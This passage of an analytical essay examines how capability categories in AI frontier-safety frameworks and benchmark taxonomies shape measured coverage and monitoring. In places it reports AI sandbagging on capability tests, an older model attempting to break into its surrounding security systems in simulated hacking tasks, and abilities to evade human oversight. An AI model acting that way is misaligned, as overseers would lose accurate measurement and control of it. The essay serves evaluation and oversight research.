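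A sensible argument for the criterion is that a threshold nobody can test either never triggers a response or triggers one arbitrarily. OpenAI uses Research Categories to keep attention on the remaining dangers. If OpenAI finds that a model sandbags, the company must use a method that overcomes this or assume a conservative upper limit for the model's true ability. For nuclear risks, it would strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government. Unlike Tracked Categories, however, Research Categories have no High or Critical thresholds, and OpenAI does not promise to measure them for each major release.

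Sandbagging fits awkwardly in that group because it affects the measurement of everything else. A model that deliberately did badly on a biology test could cross a Tracked threshold without anyone noticing.

A better answer to poor measurement is to shift the burden of proof. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It did so with Astra in August, and Google's tracked level for misalignment uses similar wording. This makes weak tests much less dangerous, since doubt leads to more caution instead of less. It also makes the categories less informative, because outsiders can't tell from the label alone whether a model has a dangerous ability or its developer no longer has tests that could rule it out.

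OpenAI later gathered direct evidence when it tested Astra. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While taking the new version, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. Experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke into both. Here a category defined by harm had a clear advantage over one defined by a benchmark, because OpenAI could use other evidence to answer the same question once the original test could no longer measure further progress.

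### Subjects, general powers and tendencies

The domains in harm-based lists overlap a great deal because the lists include both subjects, such as biology, and abilities that a system can apply to any subject, such as autonomy. A model that became much better at long projects could move closer to OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks, self-improvement and loss of control all at once. A monitor might count this one advance three times, or not at all if the model stayed just below every threshold.

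"Loss of control" is an especially broad domain. In OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, a model at the highest tier of this domain outperforms the most expert humans at most complex projects, works alone for long periods and reliably avoids detection. The first of these abilities would span most of the categories in a taxonomy based on jobs or human abilities. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except for risks related to self-improvement.

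Some categories also combine what a model can do with what it tends to do. OpenAI defines undermining safeguards as an "ability and propensity", and its tests of Astra show why a monitor should separate the two. In simulated hacking tasks without the usual safeguards, an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests. Astra never did, although it is better at hacking. A single score for ability and propensity could therefore have fallen even as the underlying ability rose. Release decisions depend on the combined risk, but such a score would mislead someone tracking capabilities.

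Google responds to the problem of overlap by saying that its risk assessments necessarily include cross-cutting capabilities such as agency, tool use, reasoning and scientific understanding. It considers these as parts of its scenarios and doesn't give them levels of their own. This is probably enough for choosing safeguards. Whether a model could complete a biological attack depends on all its relevant capabilities, and a developer doesn't need to decide how much of the danger comes from biology and how much from planning. Overlap may even help developers choose safeguards, since the same hacking skill needs one set of protections against malicious users and another against a model that acts on its own.

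Dividing capabilities by routes to severe harm doesn't show enough about how AI is progressing, and thresholds make this worse. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and placed Astra at Critical in September. Any improvement between those dates left the rating at High, and Google's alert thresholds would show only that a model had come close to the next level. OpenAI's scale also has no level above Critical, so Astra's successors could become ten times better at breaking into computers without their cybersecurity rating changing.

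## How the choice and fineness of categories change measured coverage

Four tests of twelve imaginary tasks gave coverage figures from 33% to 100%, depending only on how the monitor grouped the tasks. Researchers have made similar counts for real tests and taxonomies, and their figures run from 57% to 100%. Much of that spread comes from the categories and the rules for filling them rather than from the tests.

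### One set of benchmarks, two figures

Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 to match tasks from their 43 agent benchmarks to every applicable category in O\*NET's two trees, one for jobs and one for work activities. The benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks, many of them nearly alike. To save money, the researchers drew tasks from the larger benchmarks in batches of five and stopped once new batches added few new categories. The resulting 10,288 tasks covered 56.5% of the job tree and 85.4% of the activity tree, and including the skipped tasks could only have raised these figures.

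The paper defines coverage as the share of full paths from the root of a tree to its finest level. The job tree contains 743 occupations and 5,806 task descriptions that involve computers, so a share of full paths could take almost any value. Yet every job figure in the results, for each of the 43 benchmarks and for the total, is a whole number of 23rds, rounded to one decimal place. Only 24 of the 1,001 possible percentages fit that pattern, so this can't be a coincidence. The 56.5% is almost certainly 13 of O\*NET's 23 job families, the broadest level of the tree. By the same reasoning, the 85.4% is 35 of the 41 generalized activities. Wang and colleagues do not describe the figures this way, so this is an inference from the published numbers.

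The level of classification matters because a job family counts as covered if even one task falls within it. Legal work supplied 0.3% of the benchmark examples, but it counts as covered, just as computing does. Counting occupations instead of families would almost certainly give a much lower coverage figure.

Three of the activity figures don't fit the pattern because they are ninths, which suggests that someone counted them one level up, where O\*NET has nine subgroups. TravelPlanner, a test of trip planning, has a figure of 44.4%, slightly higher than the 43.9% for OfficeBench, a test of office software. But if 44.4% means 4 of 9 subgroups, TravelPlanner might cover as few as 4 of the 41 activities (10%), while OfficeBench covers 18.

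The list of 41 activities has higher coverage than the list of 23 job families, even though finer categories usually lower coverage, because the two lists divide work differently. Job families are separated by subject matter, so adding more office tasks won't cover farming or construction, whereas the same activities recur in almost every job. Reconciling a company's accounts, for example, belongs mainly to business and finance, but it involves getting information, analyzing data, working with computers and recording the result. A single task therefore tends to cover more activities than job families. Of the benchmark tasks, 32.6% needed four or more activities, while only 8.5% spanned four or more job families.

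Tests can be spread very unevenly even when coverage is 85%. Wang and colleagues found that benchmark tasks clustered on two activities, getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when weighted by importance. Very few tasks involved dealing with other people, although most jobs require it.

### GDPval at four levels

GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, has the highest activity coverage of the 43 benchmarks and ties for the highest job family coverage. A monitor can compare GDPval's 220 public tasks, five for each of 44 occupations, with O\*NET's categories at several levels of fineness.

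| Level | Categories reached | All categories | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized activities | 24 | 41 | 59% |
| Job families | 11 | 23 | 48% |
| Occupations | 44 | 1,016 | 4.3% |
| Task statements | 220 (assumed) | 18,796 | 1.2% |

The top two rows come from the counts by Wang and colleagues, and the third from GDPval's design. The last row assumes that each public task matches exactly one statement and that no two tasks match the same one. Some tasks probably match several statements, so the true figure could be a few percent.

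The occupation figure is slightly too low because it is based on O\*NET's list, which splits some of the 831 occupations in US wage statistics. GDPval chose its occupations from those 831 and covers 5.3% of them. Weighting occupations by total pay, the criterion GDPval used to choose them, would raise the figure further.

All these numbers correctly describe the same 220 tasks. The 48% is useful for checking whether a test has touched many broad kinds of work. The 4% is the appropriate figure for predicting how AI will do in an occupation picked at random, because GDPval has no direct evidence for about 19 occupations in 20.

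### The same 41 activities, with a different result

The rule for assigning tests to categories can matter as much as the categories. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) uses the same 41 activities to help banks compare language models. Hudson collected 452 benchmarks, more than ten times as many as Wang and colleagues, but those benchmarks covered only 24 activities (59%). The other 17 are mostly physical or managerial, such as operating vehicles, staffing a department and resolving conflicts.

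Part of the difference between 24 and 35 comes from the choice of tests. Wang and colleagues included simulations of social life and physical work, one of which, Sotopia, alone covered 19 activities. Hudson used scores that developers and testers publish for language models, many of which come from exam questions.

GDPval is in both collections, so we can use it to see the effect of the assignment rule separately. Wang and colleagues labelled each GDPval task with every activity it involved, then combined the results. This gave GDPval 24 activities, as many as all 452 of Hudson's benchmarks combined. Hudson assigned each benchmark as a whole, by hand, according to what it mainly measures, and placed GDPval (in the version that Artificial Analysis runs) under no more than 11 activities. GDPval therefore covers at least twice as many activities under Wang and colleagues' rule as under Hudson's.

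Even under the stricter rule, some categories count as covered on weak evidence. Hudson assigned 21 benchmarks to "Assisting and Caring for Others". Two test conversations about health, but nine are versions of MMLU, the multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and the rest include a translation test and a set of questions about weapons. High scores on these would not show that a model could look after a patient. Other activities have very few tests. Controlling machines, for example, has one, while processing information has 328. Hudson calls the mapping a candidate that others should check.

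Hudson then used a crosswalk to map the 41 activities to 38 areas of banking, such as payments and marketing. Each area includes one to ten activities. According to Hudson's lists, at least 37 of the 38 areas include an activity that a benchmark covers, so coverage rises from 59% to at least 97% with no new benchmarks. For example, "Buildings, Equipment and Facilities" includes six activities, among them repairing machinery and moving objects. It counts as covered because the six also include inspecting equipment, to which Hudson assigned 107 benchmarks. Most of these consist of questions about images or screenshots.

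Monitoring more categories does not always provide more information. Trade banking and wholesale trading, for example, both draw only on analyzing data, so every model gets the same score in both.

Coverage also doesn't measure whether anyone has run the tests. Hudson distinguishes the number of benchmarks for a banking area from the share of models with at least three relevant scores. Areas that depend on specialist financial or regulatory tests score low on the second measure because few developers report those results.

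### Empty categories and almost empty ones

A category with no tests at all gets attention, and the best-known example concerns European law. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists 13 capabilities and 9 propensities (tendencies) that developers should consider when they assess severe risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) sorted 194,955 questions from six well-known question sets into these categories. MMLU supplied 115,700 of the questions and BBQ, a test of social bias, supplied 58,492. The rest came from BIG-Bench Hard, CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers compared three models with human experts, then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort the questions.

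Three capabilities had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and automated AI research. By the usual formula, coverage is 10 out of 13, or 77%. But several of the other ten had very few questions, with 5 for autonomy, 11 for self-reasoning, 17 for CBRN weapons, and 31 for offensive hacking. The result depends heavily on how many questions a category needs before it counts as covered.

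| Questions needed | Capabilities covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 77% |
| 10 | 9 | 69% |
| 100 | 6 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 8% |

Only one capability, processing several media such as text and images, has more than 1,000 questions. Prandi and colleagues consider even that count misleading, because most of these questions describe something visual in words and include no picture.

The zeros probably depend in part on which tests the researchers chose. They picked sets whose questions might bear on the code's categories and left out tests of coding and mathematics. Their first list of tests that developers commonly report included SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software, and SecureBio, a biology test, but neither is among the final six. The three capabilities with zero coverage all involve doing something over many steps, such as running experiments or copying files to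 another computer, which written questions were unlikely to test well. One of the 43 benchmarks in the O\*NET study, MLE-Bench, has agents build machine-learning models, so adding it would probably have given automated AI research some coverage.

The zeros are therefore good evidence that six popular question sets do not directly measure whether a model could escape human control, but they do not show that no such test exists. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that outside organizations such as METR run more specialised evaluations, often in confidence, and reply that they were studying the evidence developers commonly publish. That is reasonable for a study of legal compliance, but a monitor should not assume that the zeros apply to all evaluations.

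The small counts are also less certain than they look. Experts labelled 597 questions to check the sorting, and Gemini's capability labels agreed with theirs at 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only 17 of the 194,955 questions had the CBRN label, so a sample of 597 would probably contain none of them. Although the check covers the common categories well, it provides almost no evidence about the rare ones, which here include some of the most dangerous.

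Grouping the categories raises measured coverage to 100%. Prandi and colleagues combined the capabilities and propensities into the code's four main risks: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, CBRN weapons and loss of control. Every risk then had questions. Loss of control had the fewest, with 844, and it includes all three capabilities that had none. Of its questions, 813 concern misalignment, and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. The CBRN group has 3,396 questions, but only 17 are about the weapons. Another 1,353 are about lawlessness in general, and the researchers also counted those toward cyber offence.

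*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., September 2026) describes a public dashboard with the same difficulty. The dashboard arranges 19 benchmarks under the four risks and reports results for 18 models on 1,188 items. It gives all four risks scores and letter grades, but it has 11 tests for harmful manipulation and one for loss of control, a set of forced-choice questions about whether the model wants power, resources or survival. At best, these questions measure a tendency, so the dashboard grades loss of control without testing the capabilities that would make it possible. A model could give reassuring answers to every question and still be able to evade oversight.

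Emmerson and colleagues say that coverage is uneven and that experts could reasonably choose other tests. They also let readers open each category to see what it contains, which is an improvement on showing only a grade. But readers may still not understand the limits. In a survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood what the score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it does not represent.

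### Full domains with narrow contents

A broad category that contains hundreds of studies can also have large gaps. In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) built a taxonomy of 14 cognitive domains and 91 narrower subskills. They used it to sort 15,934 papers that focused on language models, drawn from 31,505 papers at four major AI conferences between 2023 and 2025. Three AI models labelled each paper, and a fourth settled cases where they disagreed too much.

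At least 75 papers directly studied each of the 14 domains, so domain coverage is 100%. The published results list the three most common subskills in each domain, which is 42 of the 91, so subskill coverage is at least 46% and could be much higher.

Within each domain, Fang and colleagues calculated the share of papers that dealt with the most common subskill. The median across the 14 domains was 97.9%. This doesn't show that other subskills are rarely studied, because a paper can have several subskill labels and the other subskills could also have high shares.

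| Domain | Papers | Most common subskill | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 722 | Selective, 99% | Sustained, 22% | Orienting, 9% |
| Moral reasoning | 100 | Judgment, 100% | Motivation, 20% | Action, 11% |
| Reasoning | 3,388 | Deductive, 68% | Inductive, 63% | Analogical, 54% |
| Meaning in language | 3,551 | Of phrases and sentences, 91% | Of words, 87% | Of longer passages, 85% |
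| Median of all 14 domains | | 98% | 66% | 46% |

The bottom row shows that research is concentrated, though much less than the 97.9% suggests. In the typical domain, two-thirds of the papers also deal with the second subskill and nearly half with the third. Attention and moral reasoning are the clearest examples of narrow domains. Only 158 of the 722 papers on attention deal with sustaining it, which probably matters more as AI systems take on longer projects. A monitor who saw only the total could easily think the subject well covered.

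The procedure may also have inflated the subskill shares. A domain label normally needed support from two of the three models, but Fang and colleagues pooled the subskills suggested by every model that had chosen the domain, so a subskill could be counted on one model's suggestion. The figures also describe what researchers study and only indirectly what anyone can measure, because a paper that improves a model's selective attention may not contain a test that a monitor could reuse.

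### The same problem in geography

Geographers have known this effect for decades as the modifiable areal unit problem. When they add up cases by area, for instance to compare rates of illness, the results depend on the areas they use. Part of the problem is scale, since a town with an average rate of illness may contain a street where the rate is very high. The other part is zoning, since moving the boundaries can change the results even if the areas stay the same size. Political parties exploit this when they redraw electoral districts to win more seats with the same votes.

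The fall in GDPval's measured coverage from 48% to 4% is a scale effect. The contrast between job families and activities is closer to a zoning effect, because neither list is a subdivision of the other.

The comparison with geography also points to a less obvious danger. Measurements for large areas tend to be more strongly related than measurements for small ones, because local peculiarities cancel out in an average. The same should happen with AI scores. Suppose that a model's score on any task is the sum of its general ability and something specific to that task, and that both vary equally between models. If two domains each average the scores of k different tasks, the correlation between the domains is:

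correlation = k ÷ (k + 1)

With one task in each domain, the correlation between domains is 0.5. With four it is 0.8, and with 19 it is 0.95, although the abilities are the same in all three cases. A monitor with very broad domains may therefore see them rise and fall together, conclude that the divisions don't matter, and merge them further, even though much of the correlation came from the breadth of the domains.

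Geographers usually know where each case is, so they can redraw the boundaries and recalculate. This is harder with tasks, because they have no agreed location and people can disagree about which ones are neighbours.

### What finer categories cost

Broad categories hide a lot, but the number of tests limits how finely a monitor can divide them. Suppose a monitor can run 1,188 questions, the number of items in the dashboard, and spreads them evenly over 91 subskills. A new model improves by 50 percentage points on one subskill and stays the same on the rest. The table shows what the monitor would see after sorting the questions into 4, 14, 41 or 91 equal categories. The errors shown are the largest possible, which occur when the success rate is near 50%.

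| Categories | Questions in each | Margin of error on a score | Rise in the affected category | Rise ÷ standard error of the change | False alarms expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 297 | ±6 points | 2 points | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 14 | 85 | ±11 points | 8 points | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 41 | 29 | ±18 points | 23 points | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 91 | 13 | ±27 points | 50 points | 2.6 | 4.6 |

With four categories, the jump is smaller than the noise, and the monitor would almost certainly miss it. With 91 categories, each score is very imprecise, but the jump stands out more because it is no longer diluted. But chance alone would make four or five other categories appear to change at the usual 5% significance level. To keep the risk of any false alarm near 5% across all 91, the monitor would have to ignore changes of less than about 3.5 standard errors, including this jump of 2.6.

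The monitor could give every subskill 297 questions, or about 27,000 in total. That may be practical for multiple-choice questions that a computer marks. GDPval's human graders took over an hour for each comparison, so at that rate a single model would need more than 27,000 hours of expert time. The monitor would need fewer questions if it treated a jump in a small category as a reason to retest, and wrote new questions only for the categories that jumped. Four or five false alarms are tolerable if each one takes a few hundred questions to rule out. Asking both models the same questions also reduces the noise.

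Averages can also hide differences within a single question. Emmerson and colleagues put each question to the models in several altered forms, including different wordings and a realistic workplace scenario, and scored how safely they responded. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 3.7 Flash both averaged about 72 out of 100, but they scored 36 and 49 when only the worst response to each question counted, a difference that doesn't show in their averages. Across all 18 models, the worst-case score was 14 to 37 points below the average. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because the worst of several tries can't be better than the average. A model that gets each of five versions right 80% of the time, with independent errors, gets all five right only 33% of the time.

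Finer categories also make tasks harder to classify, because every added boundary creates more ambiguous cases. Wang and colleagues give the example of building a music recommendation system, which could count as media or computing. In a taxonomy that divides domains into subskills, two people who choose the same subskill also agree on the domain, but people who agree on the domain may still choose different subskills. If they agree on the domain 85% of the time, and on the subskill in 80% of those cases, they agree on the subskill only 68% of the time overall.

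| Study | Categories | What people checked | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 23 job families | Labels for 90 tasks | 90.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | 41 activities | Labels for 90 tasks | 89.3% |
| Prandi and colleagues | 9 propensities | Labels for 597 questions | 0.82 (chance = 0) |
| Prandi and colleagues | 13 capabilities | Labels for 597 questions | 0.75 (chance = 0) |
| Fang and colleagues | 14 domains | Labels for 50 papers | 0.70 (chance = 0) |

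Agreement falls a little as the lists grow longer, but this is weak evidence that length is the cause. The studies sorted different things, and the percentages in the top two rows include agreement by chance. The reviewers in those rows also judged labels that GPT-5 had already proposed, which probably makes agreement easier than if they had chosen the labels themselves. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues report a check of 20 tasks from each benchmark in which agreement was higher for activities (93%) than for job families (92%), the reverse of the order in the table.

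None of these checks compares broad and narrow labels from the same taxonomy. The two experts who reviewed papers for Fang and colleagues assigned only domains, so the 0.70 does not show how reliable the 91 subskills are. Even for the broader labels, the three AI models disagreed enough that 8,583 of the 31,505 papers (27%) needed the fourth model.

Dividing results more finely also leaves less evidence that the scoring is reliable in each category. Emmerson and colleagues had two people grade the same 95 responses, and agreement between them was high, at 0.82. Only five of those responses concerned loss of control. The graders agreed on all five, but that is far too few to show that graders would usually agree about that category.

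A taxonomy can divide some domains more finely than others. Suppose a monitor uses the 14 domains with 85 questions each and worries mainly about one of them. It could split that domain into six subskills with 85 questions each, for a total of 19 categories and 1,615 questions. Splitting all 14 domains into the full 91 subskills would take 7,735 questions. The monitor could then detect a jump within the domain it worries about, but would still be very unlikely to detect small changes elsewhere. It would also have to weight its coverage figure, because the divided domain would otherwise count for 6 of 19 categories instead of 1 of 14.

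## Whether categories drawn from people fit AI systems

Splitting a domain helps a monitor only if the boundaries fall where AI abilities differ. Several lists take their boundaries from research on people, and the main argument for doing so is stability. The OECD calls human abilities "relatively fixed over time" and expects a list based on them to stay informative until AI surpasses the full range of human performance.

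Hernández-Orallo objects that a human category may group things that have little in common, just because they go together in people. Chess and Go seem similar, and a person who plans well might do well at both. Computers passed the best human chess players in the late 1990s, but took about 20 more years to reach human level at Go, using completely different methods. Anyone monitoring strategy games as a single domain would have overestimated computers at Go for most of that time.

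Human categories may also separate similar abilities because the brain happens to handle them in different places. For example, Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC) treats visual and auditory processing as separate abilities, but engineers can train the same kind of neural network to do either.

The human standard also changes somewhat over time. Hernández-Orallo points out that people remember fewer facts now that they can look them up, and he would let people use their usual tools during a test. "Human level" would then rise as the tools improved.

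### Measurement invariance

Anyone who compares people with AI systems on the same test assumes measurement invariance, which means that the test relates to the ability in the same way in both populations. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, start from a standard model of a test score:

score = a + b × ability + noise

Here a is the score of someone whose ability is zero, and b is how much the score rises with each unit of ability. The test is invariant if everyone with a given ability has the same chance of each score, whichever population they belong to. In this model, that requires a, b and the spread of the noise to be the same for both populations. A weaker version, metric invariance, requires only b to be the same.

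A memory test designed for people can mislead when given to a language model. In the test, a person repeats a list of digits that the tester reads out. Suppose the number of digits repeated is about a + b × working memory, and that a is 2 and b is 1 for people. Someone with 5 units of working memory then repeats about 7 digits. Psychologists find the test useful because people who do well on it also tend to do well on other tasks that need working memory, such as mental arithmetic. But a language model can copy the list from its context window. It would repeat all 20 digits of a 20-digit list however badly it keeps track of changing information, so for the model a is 20 and b is 0. A monitor who applied the human formula would credit the model with 18 units of working memory and expect it to be very good at mental arithmetic.

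Sühr and colleagues compare this mistake to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where nobody would take a reading of zero to mean that the robot was dead.

The clearest evidence of such failures comes from personality and attitude tests. These often include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and most people who agree with one disagree with the other. *GYROval* (2026) cites a study by Meyer and colleagues, who gave 29 psychological tests to 56 models. Average answers to the two kinds of statement had correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 in people, but between +0.61 and +0.81 in models, meaning that models that agreed with one kind tended to agree with the other. Habits of answering, such as agreeing with everything, explained 81% to 90% of the variation between models but only 9% to 16% of the variation between people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric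 Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) also reports that models' answers do not reproduce the five broad traits that psychologists find in people.

Ability tests have right answers, so a habit of agreeing can't distort them in the same way. These results are therefore a reason to be careful with human tests in general, but they don't show that reasoning or memory is a bad category for AI.

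Researchers also disagree about how strictly to require invariance. According to *GYROval*, a widely used index of social values fails strict invariance even between countries, and the index's creator rejects the requirement. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) instead holds that researchers must show invariance before they can interpret a comparison between groups. But it adds that a poor fit may come from the test rather than from a missing ability. A monitor whose memory test fails should therefore redesign the test before giving up the category. A test that makes the model update the list several times, for example, would be harder to pass by copying.

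### Whether hard for people means hard for AI

People who can solve the hard problems in a subject can usually solve the easy ones, but AI systems are less predictable. In the best-known example from early 2026, AI systems won gold medals in mathematics but miscounted the objects in a picture, which is a different ability. Unevenness within a single category is a bigger problem for reporting by category. For example, *A Definition of AGI* puts deduction, planning and inferring a hidden rule from feedback under on-the-spot reasoning. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction and planning but none for inferring the rule, which a well-educated adult can do.

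*RIDE* (2025) measured the mismatch in mathematics by comparing human ratings of how hard problems are with difficulty estimates based on the answers of 35 models. The rank correlation was only 0.34, where 0 means the two orders are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. Kendall's tau, a second statistic, was 0.25, which means that the problem people rated harder in a pair was also harder for the models only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

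Human and model difficulty can match much more closely than in *RIDE*. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews attempts to use models in place of human test-takers. In one, by Liu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 reproduced the human order of difficulty with a rank correlation of 0.87, but the match varied widely between subjects and tests. Part of the gap in *RIDE* may also come from the human ratings, which reflect how much reasoning a problem seems to need rather than how often people get it wrong.

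Mollick found in November 2026 that the newest models make fewer simple mistakes, so the most embarrassing examples may become outdated. A monitor still has to check the easy tasks in each category, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends including tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Saying that a system has reached "level 3" of an ability is also risky if the levels follow the human order of difficulty. The OECD avoids part of this problem because it orders its levels by how hard they are for AI.

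### What benchmark scores have in common

Psychologists found the CHC categories in patterns in people's test scores. Researchers can run the same analysis on AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. If the human categories fit AI, the benchmarks should form similar groups, but many studies find only one group.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed benchmark scores that Artificial Analysis had published by July 2026. The data covered 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, and 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, at 0.79 on average. A single component accounted for 79% of the variation in scores. If the twelve benchmarks were unrelated, each would account for about 8%. Zhu had decided in advance to keep only factors larger than random data would produce, and only one met that test.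 In people, the largest component typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation, according to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found one factor, which explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70%, but kept three factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found one dominant factor with a standard analysis and three factors with a different statistical model of the same data. Zhu mentions a study by Maimon and colleagues that used looser rules and found eight factors among 60 models on 44 benchmarks. The number of factors evidently depends on the method and the choice of tests as well as the models.

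Even a very strong general factor doesn't mean that AI has only one ability. As with people, factor analysis can't detect anything that all models do equally well or badly. If every model in a study lacked long-term memory storage, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, the analysis would find no factor for it, even though that weakness might be the most important thing to report.

The ADeLe Team, which developed an alternative to factor analysis, makes this point in a 2026 essay. The team adds that it is inconsistent to believe both that models have only one to three underlying capabilities and that their abilities are jagged. But the statistical result is compatible with jaggedness, because most models could share the same strengths and weaknesses and differ mainly in how advanced they are overall.

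Progress over time also makes abilities look more closely connected. Suppose release date explains half the variation in coding scores and half in mathematics scores, and nothing else links them. The two would still correlate at 0.5, because newer models are better at both. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half the variation in the general factor. That factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share, and 59.6% after removing the effect of date, though the estimate is uncertain enough to be compatible with no drop.

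Krakauer instead compared models from the same period. On four benchmarks, the largest component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models released after reasoning models appeared in September 2024. He suggests that AI systems may have begun to specialise, but acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm it. Even if the four benchmarks were unrelated, the largest component would explain roughly 60% of the variation among four models by chance, so the 64% is very weak evidence for or against specialisation.

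The patterns that remain after accounting for the general factor do not look much like human psychology. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a second, borderline component in its data, which it summarised as being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and mathematics. No theory of human abilities has such a category. "Claudiness" refers to Anthropic's Claude models, and the pattern probably reflects what a developer chose to work on. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tested six possible structures on more than 4,000 models. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark predicted held-out answers at least as well as any of the others. The benchmark factors may reflect differences in test format as much as differences in the abilities required.

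A strong general factor means that a monitor who only wants to rank models can do nearly as well with a few varied tests as with many domains. Extra domains do add some information. Zhu predicted scores on four tests of work-like tasks, including GDPval, from the other benchmarks. An average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The factors did better than the average with the statistical methods that fitted best, but worse with others. Most models' domain scores are close to what their overall scores suggest, so domains are most useful for finding exceptions, such as a model that is much better at one kind of work than its overall score implies.

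### Rating tasks by what they demand

A category is also useful if it predicts which tasks a system will pass. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tested this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025; published in *Nature* in 2026), using a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). They rated what each question demands, then inferred a model's abilities from the demands it could meet.

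| Group | Scales | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| General abilities | 11 | Logical reasoning; attention; understanding other minds |
| Knowledge | 5 | Natural sciences; everyday knowledge |
| Other sources of difficulty | 2 | How unusual the task is; how long a competent person would need |

A nineteenth measure records how hard the answer is to guess. The abilities come from the list of 14 that co-author Hernández-Orallo helped develop from research on people, animals and AI. Zhou and colleagues leave out working memory and processing speed because they think these categories reveal little about AI.

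Each scale runs from 0, for a task that doesn't need the ability, to 5 and above. For example, suppose Sally puts a marble in a basket and someone moves it while she is away. A question about where she will look for it might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with ratings that five people had agreed on.

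A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the testers had added many more of the hardest questions, that percentage would have fallen below 40%, but the ability would have stayed at 4.3. The scales have no upper limit, so testers can add harder levels without changing the old ones. Because each ability is calculated from one model's results, adding new models to the study doesn't change it, whereas it can change factors.

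For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict from the ratings whether the model would answer a question correctly. They compared it with programs that worked from the question's text. The figures below show how often each program would give a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong.

| What the prediction uses | New questions from familiar tasks | Questions from unfamiliar tasks |
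|---|---|---|
| ADeLe ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| The text, read by a language model trained for the purpose | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| The text, reduced to an average of its words | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| The model's average score | 0.50 | 0.50 |

ADeLe's lead over the trained language model is small here. On entirely unfamiliar benchmarks, ADeLe's figure fell to 0.75, but the other two programs got much worse. Once the ratings exist, training ADeLe also takes only 4 seconds per model, compared with 300 hours for the language model.

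This is probably the best evidence that categories partly inspired by human psychology can predict what AI will do on new tasks, but it is weaker evidence for these particular categories. The ADeLe Team call the time a task would take a person "a very predictive dimension", but time is not an ability. Zhou and colleagues also got comparably good predictions using only the six most useful scales. The ADeLe Team conclude that the initial choice of taxonomy matters little, as long as researchers test how well it predicts and then select the dimensions that help.

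The results support some boundaries between human abilities more than others. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while training a model to reason step by step improved its logical and quantitative reasoning, even in small models that knew much less. This fits the old distinction in human psychology between reasoning and knowledge. Desai and colleagues found no such division between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, perhaps because most benchmarks require both. ADeLe avoids this problem by rating each question separately. But training in reasoning also improved models' understanding of other minds, which human taxonomies often treat as a separate ability, though this result is based on only about 300 questions.

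OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, is far behind current systems, and all the questions were text. Predictions for unfamiliar benchmarks got worse mainly for reasoning models, which is worrying because most leading models are now of this kind. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the drop to a shortage of very hard questions and gaps in the range of demands. The ADeLe Team want new versions to cover more powerful models and agents. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) already builds on the method to measure what models tend to do.

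### Which purposes need the categories to fit

Defenders of human categories can reply that a category doesn't have to match anything inside the AI system. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* says that the faculties it lists describe what a system can do, not how it does it. It accepts that some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to AI, and that AI systems probably have cognitive processes that people lack.

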